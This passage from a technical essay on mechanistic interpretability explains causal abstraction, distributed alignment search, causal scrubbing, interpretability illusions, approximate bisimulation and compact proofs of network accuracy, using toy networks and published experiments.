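Neither new coordinate is *lamp*, though. The display is "on" when their signs differ. With `u` and `v` for the two signs, 0 for positive and 1 for negative, network B follows this program at each press:

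`u, v := v, NOT u`
`display := u XOR v`

Every swap of `u` or `v` now has the predicted effect, both immediately and after any number of presses. No single direction in the plane works for *lamp* itself, because copying the component along any given direction into (1, 0) fails to light the lamp for at least one of the two sources, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Network B is bisimilar to the lamp program, but the results of tests on its parts fit a program with two variables better.

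Such a rotation is an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates made before matching parts of the network with the program's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of the network after some alignment map from a permitted class. Whether a network implements a program can therefore depend on which maps are permitted. In one of their examples, a circuit for hierarchical equality computes the final answer in one step and stores it next to the result for the first pair. A suitable alignment map reconstructs the result for the second pair from those two values, so the circuit formally implements the step-by-step program, though they doubt that one would want to say it does. If the alignment map may be any sufficiently powerful non-linear function, almost any program can be made to fit.

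In a real layer with hundreds of activations nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds one by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* classes it among "what-then-where" methods (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025), because the researcher first proposes a program and then looks for its variables in the network. The search works as follows:

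1. Choose a program variable, a layer, and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy. Start with a random rotation $Q$.
2. Pick a base input and a source input, and run the network on both. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the layer's activations.
3. Rotate both, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back. With $D$ for the matrix that selects those coordinates, the new activations are
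$$\hat h = Q^{\top}\big((I-D)\,Qh_b + D\,Qh_s\big).$$
4. Continue the network's run from $\hat h$, and make the matching exchange in the program to get the predicted output.
5. Adjust $Q$ to make the network more likely to give that output. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
6. After many repetitions, measure how often the prediction holds for pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

Choosing $k$ can take several searches. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes running a separate search for each value tried and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, instead used a variant called Boundless DAS. This variant learns a mask of values between 0 and 1 that determines how much each rotated coordinate takes from the source.

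*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and tested it on hierarchical equality, among other tasks. Psychologists had long used this task to study abstract thought in children and animals. Some had argued that neural networks could not generalise on it in the right way, but a trained network did. The researchers could not match the program's variables with groups of the network's neurons, but they found a perfect match by rotating one hidden layer.

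A second result from the same paper shows that a perfect match can be misleading. DAS also found a perfect match for lexical entailment, which holds when one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". But the researchers found that the part of the layer that seemed to hold this yes-or-no variable could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the two words. A swap that moves both identities also moves the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had already computed the relation. The researchers could not split the equality variables in the other task this way.

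### What interchange-intervention accuracy measures

The usual score for these tests is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the program predicts. A score of 1 over every possible swap means that intervening on the network always has the same effect on the output as intervening on the program. In practice researchers test a sample, and the score depends on which pairs of inputs they include. If base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the score is the ordinary rate of agreement between network and program. Pairs in which the variable has the same value for both inputs are nearly as easy, as the table for network B shows. A high average is more convincing when the researcher reports the score separately for swaps that should change the output.

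The score also compares only outputs, so it can be 1 for a match that the exact definition of causal abstraction rules out. For example, suppose the program that counts presses and shows "on" when the count is odd has its count matched with network A's hidden state. If the source has had three presses and the base none, the swap sets the program's count to 3 and network A's state to −1, and both displays turn on. The outputs agree after every swap, both immediately and at all later steps, so the score is 1. Yet network A's state does not determine the count, as the exact definition requires.

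A score slightly below 1 can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives the wrong answer. Its first hidden layer seems to misrepresent that pair, but a program with this exception written into it would fit the network better, and under that program the network makes no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that calling this a misrepresentation requires giving priority to the less accurate program, perhaps because it is simpler or predicts more. For a policy, the choice of program determines whether an odd action counts as an error in carrying out a plan or as evidence of a different plan.

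### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions change the value of a variable and check whether the output changes accordingly. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the variable's value the same and changes everything that should not matter. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the procedure out as an algorithm. It starts from a program and an assignment of network parts to program variables, and works backwards from the output:

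1. If the program says that a connection into a part is irrelevant, recompute what comes through it from a randomly chosen input.
2. If the connection is relevant, recompute what comes through it from a random input on which the program gives the variable the same value as before.
3. Treat the parts that feed into those connections in the same way, back to the input.
4. Measure how much of the network's original performance remains.

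In the hierarchical equality task, suppose the first pair is two triangles. Scrubbing may replace the activations for that pair with activations from a run where the pair was two squares, because the program records only that the pair matches. If the network's answer then changes, the network depends on something the program leaves out, such as the shape.

This makes scrubbing good at catching programs that ignore information the network uses, but poor at catching programs that draw distinctions the network does not. With the counting program and network A, scrubbing draws replacements only from runs with the same number of presses. Those runs all have the same hidden state, so nothing changes and performance stays perfect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that the procedure never intervenes on the program. It uses the program only to select inputs, so it cannot establish that setting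 a variable to a new value has the predicted effect.

### Interpretability illusions

DAS looks for a direction that controls the output, but in 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that it may find one the network doesn't ordinarily use. According to Grant and colleagues, such a direction combines activity that has no effect on the output with a dormant direction, one that could affect the output but doesn't vary from input to input.

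A network E, which uses three numbers to store whether the lamp is on, shows how this can happen. Its state $(x, y, z)$ is (0, 0, 0) when the lamp is off and (1, 0, 1) when the lamp is on. The display is "on" if $2y + z$ is greater than ½. In ordinary runs $y$ is always 0, so the display depends only on $z$. The number $x$ is a copy that nothing reads.

Now swap the sum $x + y$ between runs and leave $x - y$ and $z$ alone:

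- With an "off" base and an "on" source, the sum becomes 1 and the difference stays 0. The state is (½, ½, 0), so $2y + z = 1$ and the display turns on.
- With an "on" base and an "off" source, the sum becomes 0 and the difference stays 1. The state is (½, −½, 1), so $2y + z = 0$ and the display turns off.

Every swap has the predicted effect, so interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. The rotation passes information from the unused copy $x$ into $y$, which then behaves in a way it never does in an ordinary run. Causal scrubbing doesn't detect this either. If it takes the sum from a run with the same lamp value and everything else from a random run, the display is still always right.

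A simple further check is to swap $x$ and $y$ together as two separate numbers, which exchanges both their sum and their difference. With an "off" base and an "on" source, the state becomes (1, 0, 0) and the lamp stays dark. This larger part of the network contains the successful direction, yet it fails the test that the direction alone passed. If the direction really stored *lamp*, it would be strange for the swap to fail when one copies more of the same source state.

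Wu and colleagues disputed the charge of illusion in a reply. The method can be defended, at least for network E, because the exact definition of causal abstraction holds for the sum as well as for $z$, and the effect of overwriting the sum is real. Someone who wants to control the lamp can use either. The definition doesn't require a variable to have only one location, or the network to normally use the location that a search finds. On this view, the mistake is to infer that a direction that controls the display is also where the network stores the lamp's state.

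That seems right, but people usually run these tests to learn how a network works when nobody is intervening. The objection still holds for that purpose. The state (½, ½, 0) never occurs in normal runs, so the success of the swap is weak evidence about how the network works in them.

### Activations off their usual range

Grant and colleagues examined how often common interventions produce such unusual activations. They tested Boundless DAS and two other techniques. One adds the average difference between two classes of activations, and the other rebuilds a layer's activations from a learned set of features. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differ from each other, even when the intervention had the desired effect on behaviour.

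An unusual state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix, any change that the matrix sends to zero has no effect on the result. Network A uses only the sign of its hidden state, so if we overwrite −1 with −0.7, a value that never otherwise occurs, the display stays correct at every later step. But a change that is harmless to a claim about a layer's output may still undermine a claim about how individual activations inside the layer produce that output.

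The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under an intervention. In their example, a state of four numbers feeds three units, and the network assigns the state to class A if any unit is active. Each of the two natural A states activates the first or second unit, and the two natural B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B states makes the network assign both to class A, which seems to confirm that this difference encodes the class. But one of the altered states activates only the third unit, which no natural state activates. When the researchers moved this altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the network no longer assigned it to class A.

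The same altered state can also cause errors later. Grant and colleagues added a third possible answer, C, and another number that represents the context. The altered state still gives A in many contexts, but in some it gives C, which the context alone would not produce. Network B fails in the same way at (1, 1), where the display is right until the next press. Ruling out such failures completely would require testing every context, which is rarely feasible.

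One remedy is to penalise the search for producing unusual activations. For each swap, Grant and colleagues averaged natural activations from inputs where the program's variables have the values the swap is meant to produce, then penalised the distance between the altered activations and this average. In the Boundless DAS experiment, on a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy.

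They also ran a smaller experiment with artificial activations from ten classes, comparing a search that used only behaviour with one that used only a version of the penalty. The distance between altered and natural activations was 0.032 for the first search and 0.007 for the second, but their accuracies were nearly equal, at 0.997 and 0.9988. When the researchers applied each alignment to classes it had not been fitted to, the one from the second search did better. A larger distance during fitting was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes.

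Keeping interventions close to natural activations reduces the risk of a hidden pathway but does not remove it, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. They tried their method mainly in simple settings. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions depart from natural activations and test the same intervention in different contexts.

### Interventions on a policy that acts over time

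For a policy with memory, the obvious place to intervene is the hidden state between two steps. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* applies DAS this way to sequence tasks, making swaps at individual time steps. This is more complicated for a policy, because its next action changes what it observes afterwards.

Suppose a taxi policy stores its fuel level in memory, and a researcher overwrites "ten units" with "three". According to the program, the taxi should then turn towards the fuel station. If the taxi also observes a fuel gauge, the next reading contradicts the altered memory, and both the network and the program must resolve the conflict. To avoid this, one can hold the environment fixed and compare only the next action. Grant and colleagues define the predicted behaviour for DAS similarly, changing the program's variable while leaving the environment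 as it was. But comparing a single action may miss a failure that appears a step later, as with network B. A fuller test would continue running the altered network and the altered program in separate copies of the environment and compare their actions throughout.

The choice of source run also matters more than it does for the lamp. The Sokoban policy's path channels hold planned moves for particular squares on one board. Copying them from another puzzle could give the policy a plan that runs through a wall, and the researcher would then learn little about how the policy uses a sensible plan. It would be better to use two runs on the same board with different workable routes. The researcher could then use the program to predict which box the policy should push, and check whether it does.

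## Approximate relations and the growth of error

Network A alternates between exactly +1 and −1 because somebody chose its weights by hand. Training usually leaves small errors, so a trained version might multiply its state by −0.998 at each press. The pairs (+1, 0) and (−1, 1) would then fail after one step. For a lamp, we can easily fix this by pairing every positive state with 0 and every negative state with 1. But many policies output a number, such as a steering angle, and a trained network and a short program will almost never give exactly the same angle. Under the exact definitions, a program that is off by a thousandth of a degree fails, just like one that steers into a wall.

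### Approximate bisimulation

Control engineers had the same problem with physical systems, and in 2007 Antoine Girard and George Pappas proposed approximate bisimulation to address it. According to *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024), it was meant to compare hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete steps, while allowing a limited distance between their outputs. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008) call requiring equal outputs "quite strong" when a distance between outputs is defined.

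For a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$, an $\varepsilon$-approximate bisimulation is a bisimulation in which the outputs at two related states may differ by up to $\varepsilon$ instead of having to be equal. Each system must still match every step of the other, and the resulting states must again be related. If only the program has to match the network's steps, the relation is an approximate simulation. *Dynamic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) uses this form, in which both systems receive the same input. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) lets the inputs differ as well, which would suit a program that receives rounded sensor readings. *$S^3$* (2026) measures the two directions separately, each by the smallest tolerance for which an approximate simulation exists.

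Approximate relations still chain, but their tolerances add up. If a network stays within 0.1 of a detailed program, and that program stays within 0.1 of a shorter one, the network is only guaranteed to stay within 0.2 of the shorter one.

The definition requires the same tolerance at every step, however long the run. Keeping the error added at each step small does not guarantee this, because the next step starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

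### From one step to many

Let $r_t$ be the ideal state of network A after $t$ steps, always +1 or −1, and let $h_t$ be the state of a trained version. The ideal update is $F$, the trained update is $f$, and the error is $e(t) = |h_t - r_t|$. Two numbers describe the trained update:

- $d$ is the largest error that one step makes when it starts from an ideal state, so $|f(r,x) - F(r,x)| \le d$.
- $L$ is the most by which a step can stretch the distance between a state and the ideal one, so $|f(h,x) - f(r,x)| \le L\,|h-r|$.

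The distance from $h_{t+1} = f(h_t,x)$ to $r_{t+1} = F(r_t,x)$ is at most the distance from $f(h_t,x)$ to $f(r_t,x)$ plus the distance from there to $F(r_t,x)$. Hence

$$e(t+1) \le L\,e(t) + d.$$

Starting from no error, the bound is $d$ after one step, $Ld + d$ after two, and in general

$$e(t) \le d\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1}) = d\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1).$$

The display depends on the sign of the state, so the lamp may be misread once the error reaches 1. With $d = 0.01$, the bound develops as follows:

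| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 26 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With $L = 1.1$, the bound first exceeds 1 at step 26, and a network can fail that early. Suppose a button press correctly flips the sign of the state, but a step without a press changes the state from $h$ to $h + 0.1|h| - 0.11$. This gives 0.99 from +1 and −1.01 from −1, so every step from an ideal state is accurate to 0.01. Without any presses, a state that starts at 1 falls to 0.99, then 0.979, and reaches 0.017 after 25 steps. At the next step it becomes −0.092, and the lamp lights without a press. The bound guarantees a correct display for every input sequence of up to 25 steps, so testing sequences of up to that length cannot reveal the fault.

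With $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds $d/(1-L) = 0.1$, because an error of 0.1 becomes at most $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1$. All pairs in which the state lies within 0.1 of its ideal value therefore lead only to pairs of the same kind. These pairs form an approximate simulation with tolerance 0.1 if the output is the state itself. They form an exact simulation if the output is the display, since an error of 0.1 never changes the sign.

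A network with memory cannot shrink every distance this much. The states +1 and −1 have to stay about 2 apart, so the shrinking must happen separately around each of them. A network can do this by doubling its state and then cutting it off at +1 and −1, which sends every state above ½ back to exactly +1. Network B's quarter turns instead preserve distances, so $L = 1$ and errors add up. If each press turned the point 0.01 radians too far, about half a degree, the display would be wrong after 79 presses, when the accumulated error passes 45 degrees.

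### From one layer to many

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies the same argument to the layers of a feedforward network to bound the error from making the network smaller. Two neurons in a layer may merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias (a constant added to a neuron's weighted sum), and the same total weight from each merged group in the layer before. For example, if one neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from a merged pair and another receives 2 and 2, both totals are 4. Only the total matters because the neurons in the merged pair always have equal activations.

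These merges leave the network's function unchanged, but trained weights seldom match exactly, so in many networks few neurons can merge. Prabhakar therefore also allows biases and totals to differ by up to $\delta$. Two neurons that are each within $\delta$ of a third may not be within $\delta$ of each other. With $\delta = 0.2$, a neuron with total weight 1.0 can merge with one at 0.8 or one at 1.2, but the three cannot all merge. Exact merging always leads to a unique smallest network, but approximate merging may not.

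If the activations entering a layer are off by at most $\varepsilon$, those leaving it are off by at most $a\varepsilon + b$. For common activation functions, $a$ is the number of neurons in the layer before times the largest weight, and $b$ is proportional to $\delta$. Prabhakar's proof also doubles the error at each layer, because two neurons that are each within $\varepsilon$ of their group's value can be $2\varepsilon$ apart. After $k$ layers the bound is

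$$b\,\frac{(2a)^k - 1}{2a - 1}.$$

The theorem as printed has $(2/a)^k$, but its proof leads to $(2a)^k$. If layers of 100 neurons with weights of at most 0.1 are merged into 50 groups with $\delta = 0.001$, and no activation exceeds 1, then $a$ is 10, $b$ is 0.051, and the bound after three layers is about 21. This is useless for outputs that never exceed 1, even though the merged weights differed by only a thousandth. The true error may be tiny, since the bound assumes the worst case at every neuron at once.

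Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, compare the outputs of two whole networks instead. Their error is the largest difference over a set $X$ of inputs:

$$\sup_{x \in X} \lVert \Phi_1(x) - \Phi_2(x) \rVert.$$

One way to compare two networks is to build a third that runs both on the same input and subtracts one output from the other in a final layer. If one network has fewer layers, it is padded with layers that pass its values on unchanged. A tool that computes the possible outputs of a single network can then bound the difference between the two. This method has been used to replace the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with smaller ones that are faster to verify. Two networks whose outputs are close may still compute them in quite different ways.

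### Four conditions on a program and its steps

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions on the intermediate steps as well. It allows the program to be wrong on some inputs and measures how often this happens, whereas approximate bisimulation measures how large the error is. Its approach is modelled on abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for analysing a program by running it on simplified values.

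The network $t$ is split into a chain of $n$ components, such as layers, and the program into $n$ steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. An abstraction map $\alpha_i$ turns the network state after component $i$ into a program state, and a concretisation map $\gamma_i$ turns a program state back into activations. For an input $x$, let $s_i$ be the network state after component $i$, and let $p_i$ be the program state after step $i$ when the program runs by itself from the translated input $\alpha_0(x)$. Let $t_{>i}$ be the part of the network after component $i$.

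| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(s_i) = p_i$ | The program, run from the start, reaches the state read from the network. |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(s_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1}))$ | One program step, started from the network's translated state, gives the network's next translated state. |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(p_i))$ | If the program does the first $i$ steps and the network finishes, the output stays the same. |
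| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1}))))$ | If the program does only step $i$ and the network does the rest, the output stays the same. |

For every $i$, each equation must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Component equivalence is the refinement-mapping equation with exceptions allowed. Because the conditions set no limit on $\varepsilon$, every program satisfies them for some value, so the useful result of a check is the value of $\varepsilon$.

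### Why accurate components can make an inaccurate whole

Under component equivalence, every program step starts from the network's own state, so errors in earlier steps don't carry over. When the program runs by itself, step 4 takes the output of step 3 as its input, including any error.

Suppose that on some input the first $i$ steps of the program lead to the correct state, and that step $i+1$ passes the component test on that input. Then the first $i+1$ steps are correct too, because step $i+1$ receives the same program state in both cases. So the program can only end in a wrong state on inputs where at least one component fails its test. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With $n$ components that each fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs,

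$$\Pr[\text{final state wrong}] \le n\varepsilon.$$

For 20 components that are each wrong on at most 5% of inputs, the right-hand side is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

This worst case can occur if the inputs fall into 20 equal groups and component 1 fails only on group 1, component 2 only on group 2, and so on. Every component is right on 95% of inputs, but if later steps pass mistakes along, the program is wrong on every input. All 20 components would be right on about 36% of inputs if their failures were independent, and on 95% if they all failed on the same inputs. The component scores are the same in all three cases, so measuring the program's accuracy requires running the whole program.

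Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound for the two replaceability conditions only by assuming that every network component is invertible and that each $\gamma_i$ exactly reverses $\alpha_i$. The first assumption fails for ordinary layers that set negative numbers to zero.

### A network that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_3$", each with two literals (variables or their negations). The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small Transformer to decide whether random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables are satisfiable, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas. The Transformer has two blocks, each of which uses attention to move information between positions in the text, then processes it in a layer of neurons.

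The first block works as a parser. At the second literal of each clause, attention collects the clause's two literals, and the second block reads almost only from those positions. The second block then tries out truth assignments, of which five variables allow just 32. Of its 512 hidden neurons, 34 matter, and each of them responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Strong activity in any one is enough for the answer "satisfiable". The program therefore has three steps:

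`clauses := parse(text)`
`found := [neuron_rule(clauses) for each of the 34 neurons]`
`answer := any(found)`

The researchers wrote the neuron rules in two ways. The first is a simple rule that lists assignments and is true if any of them satisfies the formula. For neuron 36, it lists only the assignment that makes $x_0$ and $x_1$ true and the rest false. The second is a small decision tree, which adds an exception for this neuron. The neuron does not activate if the assignment that makes only $x_1$ and $x_3$ true also satisfies the formula.

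For the clauses, the abstraction map compares the activations with the average activations for every possible clause and picks the closest, while the concretisation map puts those averages back. For the neurons, the abstraction map checks whether each activation exceeds 0.5. With decision trees, the measured error rates were:

| Condition | Parsing | Neuron rules | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
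| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

The parser matched on every test formula if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counts as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$". If the order matters, the error is 84.9%, but the second block hardly distinguishes the two orders. The neuron rules get at least one of the 34 values wrong for almost a fifth of formulas, but the final answer is rarely wrong. Several neurons respond to the same formulas, so a mistake about one of them often doesn't change the answer.

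The simple rules got the list wrong far more often (for 30.9% of formulas) but reproduced the network's answer better, with an error of 0.29%. Anyone who compared only outputs would have chosen the less accurate description of the neurons.

The replaceability scores depend on the concretisation map setting a neuron to 2 whenever its rule is true. The network's neurons often stay below 2, and several moderately active ones may act together. Without this amplification, replacing the first two components with decision-tree rules changes 24.9% of answers. The low error in the table was therefore measured with stronger signals than the network normally produces, and such unusual states also weaken intervention tests.

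The researchers damaged the program's parser to show what the component conditions miss. The damaged parser replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time, which affects about 9.6% of formulas with ten clauses. The component scores for the neuron rules and the final answer stayed the same, because those tests start from the network's own state. The prefix-equivalence error at the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

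### Modular addition checked again

Palumbo and colleagues also checked an account that Neel Nanda and others had published in 2023. It describes a one-block Transformer that adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ and returns the remainder after division by 113. According to the account, the network works with waves:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ by their sines and cosines at five frequencies $w$, each a multiple of $2\pi/113$.
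2. It combines these into $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ with the usual formulas for sums of angles.
3. For every possible answer $c$, it adds up $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies and returns the $c$ with the largest total. At the correct answer all five cosines are 1, so no other answer can have a larger total.

The original study offered evidence resembling what the two component conditions require, but none for the prefix conditions. In the new check, the program matched on every test input, which gave an $\varepsilon$ of 0.000335.

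This result is weaker than it looks for the middle of the computation. Sines and cosines are continuous, so the program's values and those read from the network can't be expected to match exactly, and the researchers had to choose which values to count as equal. After step 2, they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. They acknowledge that their definition limits how well the equivalence conditions can test internal behaviour. For step 2, prefix equivalence is close to another test of the output, and the network's intermediate values match the trigonometric ones only roughly.

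### What a sample leaves open

All these figures come from samples, and Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method. This is the error rate at which a sample with as few failures as the observed one would have a probability of only 5%. When $n$ test inputs produce no failures, the upper end $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

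For the 80,000 formulas in the 2-SAT test set, $p$ is 0.0000374, which the table rounds to 0.004% for the parser. A perfect score is therefore compatible with one failure in about 27,000 formulas. A policy that acts ten times a second makes 27,000 decisions in 45 minutes.

The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Random formulas may never include some unusual pattern that a user would type. Replacing some of a policy's components with program steps can also lead it into situations that the test set hardly covers. Only a proof about every input can rule out rare failures, as with the highway controller that had passed 1,000 test runs.

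### How the conditions compare with causal tests

Palumbo and colleagues criticise causal scrubbing, and causal abstraction as tested in practice, for comparing only outputs. They take an example from Jérémy Scheurer and others, in which $x$ is always positive and a network stores $1/x$ where the program stores $x$. Swapping $1/x$ between two runs has the same effect as swapping $x$, so interchange-intervention accuracy is perfect. Scrubbing replaces $1/x$ only with values from runs that have the same $x$, so it changes nothing. Neither test reveals that the intermediate values differ. Palumbo and colleagues add that causal abstraction has no concretisation map and scrubbing has no abstraction map, so neither can directly express the replaceability conditions.

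A defender of causal abstraction can reply that $1/x$ is just an encoding of $x$, as −1 is an encoding of "on" in network A. The exact definition also compares more than outputs, unlike the usual score. Palumbo and colleagues concede that their own conditions do not distinguish the two programs either, unless the maps are restricted. Requiring the maps to be linear is enough, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve $1/x$. But one can impose the same restriction on causal abstraction, and the search for rotations already does so.

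Swaps between runs can also detect an abstraction map that reads an unused copy of a variable, which the four conditions miss. Network E stores the lamp as (0, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 1). Its display uses the third number, and nothing reads the first. Suppose the abstraction map reads *lamp* from the first number and the concretisation map writes the full state. All four conditions then hold with zero error. But swapping the first number between an "on" run and an "off" run does not change the display, which shows that the display does not depend on that number. Palumbo and colleagues regard the causal approaches as complementary to their own, and it seems wise to run both kinds of test for a claim about where a network keeps a variable.

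## Proofs that cover every input

Swaps between runs and sampled error rates can both miss rare failures. If a network has few possible inputs, one can run it on all of them. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which a computer can work through. With twenty such numbers there are about 10³⁶ inputs, too many for any computer. An account of the network's interior can make the check manageable again if it shows that the inputs in a large group must either all pass or all fail.

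### An explanation as a step in a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a method for proving that a network's accuracy over all its inputs is at least some number $b$. They write a computation $C$ that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and they prove by ordinary mathematics that

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M$$

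for every network $M$ of the same design. Running $C$ on one trained network then gives $b$. The whole proof consists of the mathematical argument and a record of this run, so its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

If $C$ always returns 0, the proof is valid and very short, but useless. If $C$ runs the network on every input, it returns the exact accuracy, but the proof may be impossibly long. With an explanation of how the network works, one can write a $C$ between these extremes.

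A false explanation can weaken the bound, but the proof remains valid. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) give the explanation to $C$ as a second input and require the bound to hold for any explanation, so nobody can obtain a high bound by simply asserting that the network is always right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since an accurate explanation tightens the bound and a simple one shortens the proof.

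A random sample takes less work than a proof and usually gives a closer estimate of accuracy. But the proofs by Gross and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each group. Unlike a sample, they therefore also give a bound for any other mix of the same inputs, including one that an adversary picks.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small Transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one attention layer with a single head and no layer of neurons. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and the average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

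The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The head therefore puts about 53% of its attention on the 30 in the sequence 30, 29, 29, 29, and about 93% in the sequence 30, 27, 27, 27. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but these are almost never the largest of four.

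The most accurate of the shorter proofs uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. If the 12 and the 31 in the sequence 12, 50, 31, 40 could together pull the average towards a wrong answer, then replacing the less harmful of the two with a copy of the other would pull it at least as far. It is therefore enough to check simpler sequences such as 12, 50, 12, 40 and 31, 50, 31, 40. Each contains at most three different numbers, and checking one helps to settle many other sequences.

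Even shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They bound each part of the network separately and assume the worst for each, which can be very wasteful. Suppose one part adds the largest number $m$ to a score and another part subtracts it. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −63, so the bound on the total is −63. Someone who knows that both parts depend on $m$ in this way can move the shared term from one to the other before taking minimums, and the bound becomes 0. This regrouping doubled the guaranteed accuracy in one of the proofs:

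| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Bounds parts separately, after regrouping | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Bounds parts separately, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also bounds the attention error without multiplying out its matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

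The last column gives the number of values that the proof has to look up because the explanation does not supply them. Running every sequence requires looking up 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ scores in total.

The shorter proofs lose accuracy partly because they count difficult sequences as failures without checking them. When the two largest numbers are close together, the answer depends on exactly what the head copies from the smaller one, and the proofs skip that detail. Among proofs of the same type, bounds also tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores followed the explanation's simple pattern more closely.

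The advantage of a proof over running every input grows with sequence length. For sequences of twenty numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The proof that checks simpler sequences took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Small errors that multiply

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues subtracted the strongest patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. This change is harmless because raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7.

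However, the shorter proofs are supposed to avoid multiplying out the matrices, because that takes a lot of computation. Without this step, a bound has to allow for the worst way the four remainders could combine. Multiplying together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector gives a bound of 43. Measuring each matrix's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries takes less computation but gives a bound of 2,732. A bound that large allows for as much change as raising a number by about 390, although the numbers only go up to 63. A method designed for this problem brought the bound down to 5.67, but its fastest version gave 97.

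The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, no short proof can show that they don't. The remainders here were not pure noise, however, since replacing their entries with random ones typically gave a largest difference of 1.31, well below the actual figure. The researchers suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, though this would give up certainty. A weak bound is poor evidence against an explanation, because it may only mean that the leftover errors are hard to control.

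### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The compact proofs about finding the largest number did not deal with layers of neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines such a layer in Transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. These Transformers represent numbers as waves, like the network for division by 113 described earlier. Earlier researchers had found which waves enter and leave the layer, but had checked its behaviour only by running it on every pair of numbers.

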